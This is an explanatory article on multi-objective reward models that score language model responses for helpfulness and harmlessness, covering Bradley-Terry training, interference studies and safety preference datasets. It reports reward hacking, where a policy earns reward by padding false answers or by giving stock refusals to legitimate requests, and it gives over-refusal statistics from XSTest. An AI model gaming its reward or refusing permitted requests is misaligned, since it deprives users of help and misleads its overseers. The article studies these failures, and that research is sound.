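# Multi-objective reward models for scoring language model responses on helpfulness and harmlessness

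## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to score two goals separately?

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a response and return a number that rates the response's quality. Developers of chat assistants use it as a stand-in for human judgement because people can compare a few hundred thousand pairs of responses, but a language model in training produces far more text than any team could read. Most reward models return one number, but a multi-objective reward model returns several, one for each quality (or objective) that its developers want to track. Two common objectives for assistants are helpfulness, meaning how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness, meaning how far it avoids causing or assisting harm.

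### From preference pairs to a trained model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. First, developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this third step, the language model is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose method much later work followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

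Current recipes have more stages. For mathematics and code, developers now often reward the policy using an automatic check of the answer instead of a reward model. Nobody has such a check for whether advice was useful or might hurt someone, so developers still use reward models to judge that.

The human judgements come in two forms. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt with a label for which is better on a stated criterion. An absolute rating is a grade for a single response on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4. Most reward models train on pairs, partly because people can compare two responses more easily and reliably than they can rate one, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. They can't turn pairs into ratings, because the label only records which response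 is better, and both may be bad.

Reinforcement learning is a strong optimiser, and developers usually put a brake on it. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge the policy for drifting away from it:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, one samples responses from the current policy, subtracts the frozen copy's log-probability for each response from the policy's, and averages the differences. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the policy favours responses that the frozen copy would hardly ever write.

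The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic study of both goals, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set λ to 0.001. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected they could have done without it.

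Training needs a brake because the reward model only approximates what people want. In reward hacking, a policy raises its reward score without improving, or while worsening, what the designers wanted the score to measure. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives an example of the kind of weakness that makes this possible. One reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation got 4.48. The same explanation with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, got 4.47. A longer version of the false explanation got 4.66, so a policy trained against this reward model could earn reward by padding its responses.

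This flaw matters even if the developer doesn't train the policy. In best-of-n, a developer samples *n* responses from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the sample were these three explanations, the developer would keep the long false one.

### How helpfulness and harmlessness pull apart

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to define the two goals in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote that a helpful assistant clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can, asks for missing details, and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice is sensitive or consequential. They added that what counts as harmful varies with the culture, the user and the occasion.

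Consider a user who asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Three responses will serve as a running example:

- The full answer gives the daily maximum and the gap between doses, suggests a schedule, and names another painkiller to add if the pain persists.
- The careful answer gives the same maximum and the same gap. It warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, that people with liver disease should ask about a lower limit, and that anyone who has taken too much needs help at once, even if they feel well.
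- The refusal declines to give medical advice and suggests a pharmacist.

Someone judging only helpfulness might well rank the full answer first and the refusal last, while someone judging only harmlessness might reverse the order. The refusal does well on harmlessness because it contains nothing anyone could misuse. Bai and colleagues remarked that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on their harmlessness prompts. But a refusal could also do harm, because a person in pain who gets no figure may guess one. Whether the labels reflect this depends on how the developers instructed the labellers, and Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" meant.

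The definitions of the two goals are not cleanly separate either. Askell and colleagues included an exception in their definition of helpfulness, saying that the assistant should attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". A labeller who takes that clause seriously will consider harm while grading helpfulness, so the two sets of labels will overlap. The goals are also far from completely opposed. A careful answer does reasonably well on both, and a good scorer should be able to identify it.

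### What a score means

To learn from pairs, a reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength and wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as *e* to the power of a score *r*, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores:

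$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a helpfulness scorer gives the full answer 2.0 and the careful answer 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that the full answer wins 73% of the time. If the full answer is labeled the winner, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the careful answer is labeled the winner, the loss is about 1.31, and the training step lowers the full answer's score and raises the careful answer's score. Two equal scores give a 50% prediction and a loss of 0.69 whichever response wins. When the winner's score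 is higher by 3, the loss is under 0.05, and such pairs hardly change the model.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, loss or ranking, so a score has no natural zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method of training on pairs without a separate reward model, proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL penalty. A score of 1.0 on the paracetamol question therefore can't be compared with a score of 1.0 on a request for a poem. This is a problem for harmlessness, because a scorer trained only on pairs can rank the careful answer as safer than the full one but has no point on its scale where "safe" begins. Absolute ratings do have fixed points, which is one reason to collect them.

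The gap between two responses' harmlessness scores measures how reliably people pick the same response, not how bad the harm is. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% of choices going one way, as it does for helpfulness. A mildly rude reply can produce a large gap if everybody notices the rudeness, while there may be almost no gap for a dangerously wrong dose that nearly every labeller overlooks.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey of preference learning, lists two assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, both of which it says fail in practice. The first is that preferences depend only on score differences. The second is that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C. The medicine question suggests how two goals could make preferences intransitive. Asked only which response is better, people might choose the full answer over the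 careful one because it is more direct, the careful answer over the refusal because it contains the figure, and the refusal over the full answer because the full answer might hurt someone. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If all three choices are equally common, the best-fitting scores are equal and predict 50% for every comparison. Separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness would give two orderings, each of which a score can fit.

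### One number or several

Formally, an ordinary reward model is a function *r(x,y)* with a single real number as its value, a scalar. Liu and colleagues define a multi-objective reward model as one whose value is a vector of *K* numbers, each for a different aspect of the response. With two objectives, the scores in the running example might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
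|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Careful answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Refusal | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

A scalar model has to combine all the qualities of a response into one score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal score as a weighted sum of the underlying qualities, with the true weights. It points out that training may miss this ideal because a preference label records which response won but not which quality decided it. If a labeller prefers the careful answer to the full one, the cause may be the warning about liver disease, the politer tone, or just the length. A scalar model has to infer the cause from many such pairs, and it can give weight to a feature that often accompanies good responses even where that feature is irrelevant. When the labeller judges only harmlessness, fewer explanations remain, although length and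 tone are still among them.

Scoring the goals separately only postpones weighing one against the other. A developer who wants the best of three responses must still turn each row of the table into one number or apply some other rule. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that, for reward models in general, a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not change which response wins on a single score. When two scores are added, however, the scale of each one matters. Doubling every helpfulness score in the table leaves the ranking by helpfulness unchanged, but the full answer's total overtakes the careful answer's, 3.5 to 3.0.

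### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Papers on helpfulness and harmlessness use reward models of three different builds, and a phrase like "trained for both goals" fits all of them.

A reward model trained on mixed labels learns from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and returns one score. Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of comparisons separately, then trained a single model on the pooled data. The model had to infer from the conversation which standard applied. Its score does not show how much comes from helpfulness and how much from harmlessness, so it is not a multi-objective reward model in Liu and colleagues' sense. Mixing the labels may also reduce accuracy. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that mixed models frequently did worse than models trained for one goal.

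One can instead train several models with one score each. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the best-known case, uses separate labels and separate scorers for the two goals. Its harmlessness scorer is a cost model, so a higher score means a more harmful response, and zero marks the boundary of what is safe. Comparisons between pairs of responses cannot set that zero point on their own, so the method also needs labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe. A later paper that builds on it, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while a constraint limits harm. The drawback is that developers must train and store a second scorer and run it on every response.

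One model with several heads takes less compute than a separate model for each goal. A head is a small output layer on top of a language model. In the standard scalar case, the language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called its final hidden state, and the head computes one score from that list. If the list has 4,096 entries, a second head of this kind adds roughly 4,096 weights to a model that may have billions.

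Heads can be more elaborate. *IntelliAsk* (2026), whose reward model grades research questions, keeps the language model frozen and gives each objective its own small Transformer network, which takes a summary of the last 50 tokens as input. Each head has its own loss, and training minimises the sum. Heads can also be trained on different kinds of labels. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a Bradley-Terry score and a set of separate quality scores on one shared representation, and reports that each improves the other.

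Unless the shared language model is frozen, training one head changes the representation that the other heads use. The goals can therefore still interfere with each other, a problem that separate models avoid.

In at least one experiment, the design of the reward model made a large difference to the policy. *Pragma-VL* (2026) used three reward models in turn to train a model that reads images and text. With a single-head scorer, the policy hacked the reward by giving stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike, and it ended up far worse than it started. A "parallel" scorer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave the best results on both goals. A "sequential" scorer brought only marginal gains, even though it also had a head for each goal, with their outputs fed into a final head.

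## Do the two goals interfere when one model learns both?

The two goals interfere if a reward model trained on both judges at least one of them less accurately than a model trained on that goal alone. Labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can disagree without causing interference. For example, if the labels favour full answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous requests, a model can fit them all by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. There is good evidence that the goals conflict, but less evidence on how much accuracy a model loses by learning both. The loss seems to depend heavily on the size of the model.

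### Anthropic's 2022 experiments

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At each size, they varied the training data in steps of 10%, from only helpfulness comparisons to only harmlessness comparisons. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons so that only the mixture changed, then tested every model on new comparisons for each goal.

Models trained on one goal did far worse than chance on the other. Guessing gets 50% of pairs right, so these models must have preferred the wrong response fairly consistently. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the harmlessness prompts to provoke harmful responses, so a model that has only learned to reward cooperation will tend to favour the response that goes along with the request. A model that has only learned to punish harm may favour an evasive reply to a harmless question.

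Models trained on a mixture learned both goals. For the larger models, average accuracy over the two goals climbed steeply as the data moved away from either extreme and then stayed nearly flat, so the exact proportions hardly mattered. Smaller models had a more distinct peak in the middle. Bai and colleagues also tried changing the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

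Here λ is the weight on the harmlessness loss, not the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. The researchers thought larger models might be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

Learning an extra skill doesn't always cause this kind of interference. When the same team added comparisons of summaries to the training data, large reward models did as well on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation as models trained on the separate datasets. Mixing the two goals did slightly affect calibration, meaning how well score gaps predict people's choices. A model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, while the mixed model was slightly underconfident, as people agreed with its choices a little more often than its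 scores implied.

A reward model that learns both goals can still produce an unbalanced policy. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. One policy's scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of the reward model's scores on its comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reward model was not the only source of the imbalance.

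### Learning the goal or recognising the prompt

Bai and colleagues suggested that a mixed model may first classify the prompt and then apply the matching standard. Such a model would score well on both test sets, but it might be unable to judge the harmlessness of responses to ordinary requests, because its training never included that task.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained small networks on frozen features from Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and told each network which goal to apply. They used Anthropic's comparisons together with synthetic labels that other researchers had added, so every pair had a label for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This let them vary how often the goal matched the origin of the prompt. In Anthropic's original data it always matches, because the helpfulness prompts have only helpfulness labels and the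 harmlessness prompts have only harmlessness labels.

When the match was perfect in training, a model with a separate head for each goal got 67.9% of new matching pairs right, but only 53.8% when it had to apply the other goal to the prompt. Breaking the match half the time lowered its accuracy on matching pairs to 66.0% but raised its accuracy with the other goal to 62.9%.

Network design mattered less than the data. In the half-matched condition, separate heads scored 66.0% on matching pairs and 62.9% on mismatched pairs, compared with 60.9% and 60.0% for a single network that received the goal as an extra input. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried penalizing the shared layers during training for retaining information about where a prompt came from. When 80% of the training pairs matched, this raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 58.6% to 61.3%. When all of them matched, it didn't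 help (53.5%), because the data contained no examples of the missing combination.

These networks are small and the added labels are synthetic, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a fully trained reward model, but the problem probably does. The paracetamol question from the running example reads like an ordinary request for help, so a model that sorts prompts first would score all three responses on helpfulness. It would not mark down the full answer for leaving out the warning about liver disease. Adding a harmlessness head would not fix this if that head had been trained only on prompts written to provoke harm.

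### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the most direct recent test of interference. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) and SmolLM2 (a family of small open models from 2025). They trained each of these six base models separately on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 54 reward models. Each returns a single score, so the study tests mixing the two kinds of labels, not giving each goal its own output head.

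The models were tested on 25 tasks from the reward model benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The 17 tasks on chat, reasoning and instruction-following counted as helpfulness tasks, and the eight on safety counted as harmlessness tasks.

The paper reports that mixed models often do worse than specialists, but averaging its task-by-task results gives a more uneven picture. Of the eight harmlessness tasks, five reward refusing and two reward answering a request that only sounds alarming. The eighth includes both, so the last two columns exclude it.

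| Trained on | Helpfulness tasks (17) | Harmlessness tasks (8) | Should refuse (5) | Should answer (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 51.3% | 30.5% | 10.0% | 91.5% |
| Harmlessness | 43.9% | 70.8% | 95.9% | 8.7% |
| Both | 50.3% | 60.6% | 66.0% | 60.9% |

On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models score only one point below the models trained on helpfulness alone. On the harmlessness tasks, they score ten points below the harmlessness specialists, but those specialists seem to prefer a refusal almost regardless of the request, which works well because more of these tasks call for refusing than for answering. If the two kinds of task counted equally, the specialists would average about 51% and 52%, and the mixed models about 63%. The mixed models lose 30 points on the tasks that call for refusal, which is serious if a developer cares most about catching dangerous requests. But of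 the three types of model, only the mixed ones show much sign of telling the two kinds of request apart.

### Behavioural retention

Tanwar and Atanasova introduced a measure called behavioural retention to estimate how much of the specialists' ability survives in the mixed model. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

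This measure is the share of items that at least one specialist gets right and that the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on the harmlessness tasks. It was high for simple instruction-following (0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard) and for refusing offensive requests (0.87). It was low on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better (0.24 on the Neighbor subset). Tanwar and Atanasova took this to mean that joint training preserves coarse behaviour but degrades more specialised or robust behaviour.

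The measure is very strict, however. Its denominator counts every item that either specialist gets right, as if someone always knew which one to trust. When two specialists make opposite choices, one of them is right on nearly every pair, so the denominator covers almost the whole test and retention is almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy. The paper's tables fit this closely, with retention less than seven percentage points above the mixed model's accuracy on 21 of the 25 tasks.

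On LLMBar Neighbor, the mixed models got 21% of the pairs right, compared with 23% for the models trained only on helpfulness and 74% for the harmlessness specialists. The low retention of 0.24 therefore reflects an ability that only the harmlessness specialists had. Adding the harmlessness data took away very little that the helpfulness data had taught.

Those specialists may not have had much of an ability either. Tanwar and Atanasova take the 74% to mean that harmlessness training makes a scorer more robust against responses that seem helpful but are wrong. But the same specialists got only 18% on AlpacaEval Easy, where the helpfulness specialists got 87%. If one scorer reversed every choice another made on the same pairs, their accuracies would add up to 100%. The accuracies of the two kinds of specialist add up to 105% on AlpacaEval Easy and 98% on LLMBar Neighbor, so they seem to make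 nearly opposite choices.

A simple preference about style or length could produce much of this pattern. If short, plain or reserved responses were usually preferred in the harmlessness specialist's training data, the model may have learned to score them higher whether or not they follow the instructions. It would then do badly when the fuller response is better and well when the fuller response only looks better. This explanation is an inference from the paper's tables, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not test it. Testing the specialist on pairs matched for length and style would help to distinguish such a preference from genuine robustness.

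### Looking inside the models

In the same study, Tanwar and Atanasova looked for interference among neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the middle layer of a Transformer's feed-forward blocks, and its activation is its value for a given input. For each reward model, they averaged every neuron's activation over inputs for that model's training goal and selected the top 10%. They then ablated these neurons, setting their activations to zero, and repeated the tests.

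Ablating the selected neurons in the harmlessness specialists lowered accuracy by about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and raised it by about one point on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness specialists, ablation lowered accuracy by about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 points on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova concluded that the selected neurons in each specialist support that specialist's goal and inhibit the other one.

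The losses are good evidence that the neurons matter, but the gains are weaker evidence of inhibition. If a scorer's preferences become weaker, its accuracy will drift towards 50% on everything, which means it will improve where it used to be mostly wrong. The harmlessness specialists changed in this way. Their accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest prompts that call for a refusal and rose from 6% to 33% on those that call for an answer. It also rose on AlpacaEval Easy and fell on LLMBar Neighbor. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that scores clustered closer to zero after the ablation.

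About 50% of all the neurons selected in the two specialists appeared in both sets, compared with about 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons selected in only one specialist changed accuracy by slightly more than a point at most.

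Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to test whether the shared neurons work the same way for both goals. They ran the mixed model with its shared neurons' activations replaced first by those from the helpfulness specialist, then by those from the harmlessness specialist. They scored each comparison +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.04 and random neurons +0.09, a very small difference. The evidence that the goals interfere in the shared neurons therefore comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks.

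Even there, opposite effects don't necessarily mean that the mixed model is worse. For example, if a neuron responds to refusals, the helpfulness specialist would use it to lower the score and the harmlessness specialist would use it to raise the score, so patching from the two would push the mixed model's score in opposite directions. But a good mixed model needs some way to represent refusals, and it could use this neuron well if other parts of the network detected when a refusal was appropriate. Patching shows that the specialists use the shared neurons differently, but we still need the accuracy figures to tell whether learning both goals makes the model worse.

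Similar results exist for larger language models, but for policies rather than reward models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters on either helpfulness or harmlessness preferences. About 15,000 important neurons were common to both versions. Copying the helpful version's activations of those neurons into the harmless version of Llama 2 raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 but also made it more harmful, raising its cost score by 9.7. Copying the harmless version's activations into the helpful version lowered the cost score by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. The scores moved in the same directions for Mistral and Gemma. Neurons for reasoning overlapped much less with either set, which fits Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a way that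 other skills do not. But Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on both goals for this test, so they did not measure how much joint training reduces performance on either one.

### Does a larger model remove the conflict?

All of Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models are small by current standards. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, while Anthropic's in 2022 had up to 52 billion. If scale reduces the conflict between the two goals, we would expect a good deal of it in models this small.

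Their results on held-out pairs from Anthropic's dataset are the best check for a trend because they avoid the benchmarks' uneven mix of refusing and answering. The last column below is the average of the two specialists' accuracies minus the mixed model's accuracy, rounded to a whole point.

| Base model | Helpful specialist, helpfulness pairs | Harmless specialist, harmlessness pairs | Mixed model, both kinds | Gap |
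|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 4 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 6 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's disadvantage against the specialists shrinks steadily with size and nearly disappears at 1.7 billion parameters. The GPT-2 family does not follow this trend, since its large version has the widest gap. That version may just have trained badly, because its helpfulness specialist did no better than the small version's, and its mixed model varied far more between random seeds than any other. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend, but they agree with what Bai and colleagues found over a much wider range of sizes.

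The benchmark averages also improve with size, though they make the largest model look better than it is. On the harmlessness tasks, the mixed SmolLM2 was about 19 points behind its specialist at 135 million parameters (50.7% against 69.3%) and nearly level with it at 1.7 billion (72.1% against 72.5%). But on Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the 1.7-billion mixed model got only 41% right, while its specialist got 92%. The mixed model made up the difference on requests that deserved an answer, so the average hides that the two models fail on different prompts.

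*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers evidence from larger and more recent reward models. Its models return a single score and learned from 26 million curated preference pairs. On RMB, a benchmark that reports the two goals separately, the versions built on the Qwen3 language models improved on both as they grew:

| Parameters | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| 1.7B | 72.0% | 72.2% |
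| 4B | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| 8B | 76.5% | 75.8% |

An 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 reached 82.3% and 82.8%, and training it on a larger dataset raised both scores to over 86%. A single score can therefore improve on both goals at once, at least up to this size. The results can't rule out interference, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained no single-goal models for comparison, and those might have done better still.

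Larger policies still show the conflict. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on a standard mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Training raised the model's score on Toxigen, a test for toxic text, from 51.6% to 99.99%. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures helpfulness, fell from 8.64% to 6.90%, although it improved at following precise instructions. Averaging models instead of training on the mixture gave 99.96% on Toxigen and 12.21% on AlpacaEval. At least part of the loss therefore came from how the training combined the goals, since the same base model could score higher on AlpacaEval with almost the same Toxigen score.

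The choice of training examples may also cause some of the conflict. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) trained a policy for helpfulness and then for safety, using 10,000 fixed safety examples and up to 5,000 synthetic ones whose prompts combine several intents. With more synthetic examples, the policy's win rate on helpfulness rose to as much as 73%, while the share of harmless responses stayed above 97%. This fits Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's result that reward models became more accurate on unfamiliar combinations once each kind of prompt was no longer paired with a single goal in the training data.

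## Where do separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from?

Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, so the kind of prompt shows which of the two a comparison was labelled for. Later teams asked for both labels on the same pair of responses, had labellers grade responses instead of choosing between them, or used a language model as the labeller. The instructions differ so much that a harmlessness label may not mean the same thing from one dataset to another.

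### One task for each goal

Anthropic's dataset, usually called HH-RLHF, comes from live conversations in which a crowdworker wrote a message, saw two responses, chose one, and continued from there. In the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues asked workers to seek help with any text-based task and choose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and choose the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the better one in training.

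Because the chosen response becomes part of the conversation, helpfulness conversations tend to improve from turn to turn, while red-teaming conversations get worse. After a few turns, a red-teamer may be choosing between two ways of continuing a plan that the assistant has already agreed to help with. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to trick the model fully, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. But they thought this difference between the conversations made it harder to train a model that is both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let workers choose the response that improves the conversation.

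The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The helpfulness part includes two later rounds with improved models, but 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons come from the first round. A reward model that uses this data is therefore trained on few good responses to harmful requests.

The labels are also noisy. Bai and colleagues selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than for their agreement with other people's labels. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Workers were told that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses with broken web links. They could indicate how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

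### An audit of the harmlessness data

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, about a tenth of it, and sorted the preferred responses into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant failed, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it.
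- 43.7% were harmful and won because the other response was worse.

In one conversation from the third group, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The preferred response asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead.

These categories leave room for judgement. When the auditors labelled 400 conversations a second time, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of each category hardly changed, however, so these shares seem more reliable than any single label.

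If the winning response is harmful, the crowdworker didn't necessarily make a mistake, since the worker only had to say which response was worse. Winning responses that fail to answer may be a bigger problem, because they teach a reward model that "I don't understand" is a good way to handle a difficult request.

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained policies on the data. Trained on only the helpfulness part, GPT-2 large refused almost nothing on XSTest, which mixes dangerous prompts with safe ones that sound alarming. Trained on the whole dataset, it refused 61% of the dangerous prompts and 34% of the safe ones. The test identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it probably counted some confused replies as refusals. Training also began by imitating the preferred responses, so the policy could have learned to give confused replies at that stage, without any influence from the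 comparisons.

The refusals depended heavily on which group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older". Removing training examples whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms lowered its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 34% to 23%. The same filter raised the rate for another model, Pythia, from 16% to 17%, so these terms explain only part of the problem.

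Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers too readily accept a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that poor data may be causing. Their results on identity terms support this, since an assistant can help with a safe question about a particular group without causing harm. But better data would not remove the conflict when someone asks for help with a murder.

### Two labels on the same pair

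*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects annotators' judgments of the same responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset has 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 361,903 comparisons. Many of the questions come from the openings of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, and the responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small open model.

Annotators worked in two stages. In the first, they checked each question and response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because they judged the two together, a pair with a question about bomb-making could be safe if the response firmly refused to explain it. In the second stage, they ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe responses had to rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness.

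For the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues had annotators judge safety and rank the responses in a single step. The annotators and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer was harmful and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control, and much of the ranking data was unusable. The team reports that splitting the work into two stages raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

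According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails are harmful, about the same share as in HH-RLHF. Unlike HH-RLHF, BeaverTails labels each of these responses "unsafe", and a cost model can use those labels to learn to place its zero between safe and unsafe responses.

The group's next dataset added a scale for how serious the harm is. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preferences, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity:

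- Minor harm causes slight discomfort or a limited social effect, breaks no law, and needs no outside help.
- Moderate harm may seriously injure or even kill individuals, and it requires the authorities or professionals to step in.
- Severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response.

Only about half of the preferences in the dataset have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-Alignment, the university group behind the dataset, released a main set of 83,400 rows with these separate labels and another set of 81,100 rows with one overall preference each.

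The severity scale gives a reward model information that a comparison lacks, but annotators may struggle to apply it consistently. One worked example in the guidelines assigns minor harm to advice to ambush a schoolmate and beat him with an iron rod, although the guidelines' definition of minor harm excludes anything illegal.

The helpfulness label is also not entirely separate from harm. Under the guidelines, annotators judge helpfulness first by accuracy, then by how informative and concise the response is and how well it follows instructions. They judge safety separately. Yet in one published example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response describes a method, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The second response is labeled better on both harmlessness and helpfulness. A helpfulness scorer trained on such labels will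 also learn something about harmlessness. *BeaverTails*, by contrast, counts detailed instructions for making methamphetamine as helpful but extremely harmful.

PKU-SafeRLHF avoids Anthropic's strict match between prompt and goal, but its prompts still cover a narrow range. Language models instructed to produce harmful questions wrote 77.6% of them. A reward model can learn both labels from this dataset with little training on ordinary requests like the paracetamol question.

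### Do annotators agree more when the questions are separate?

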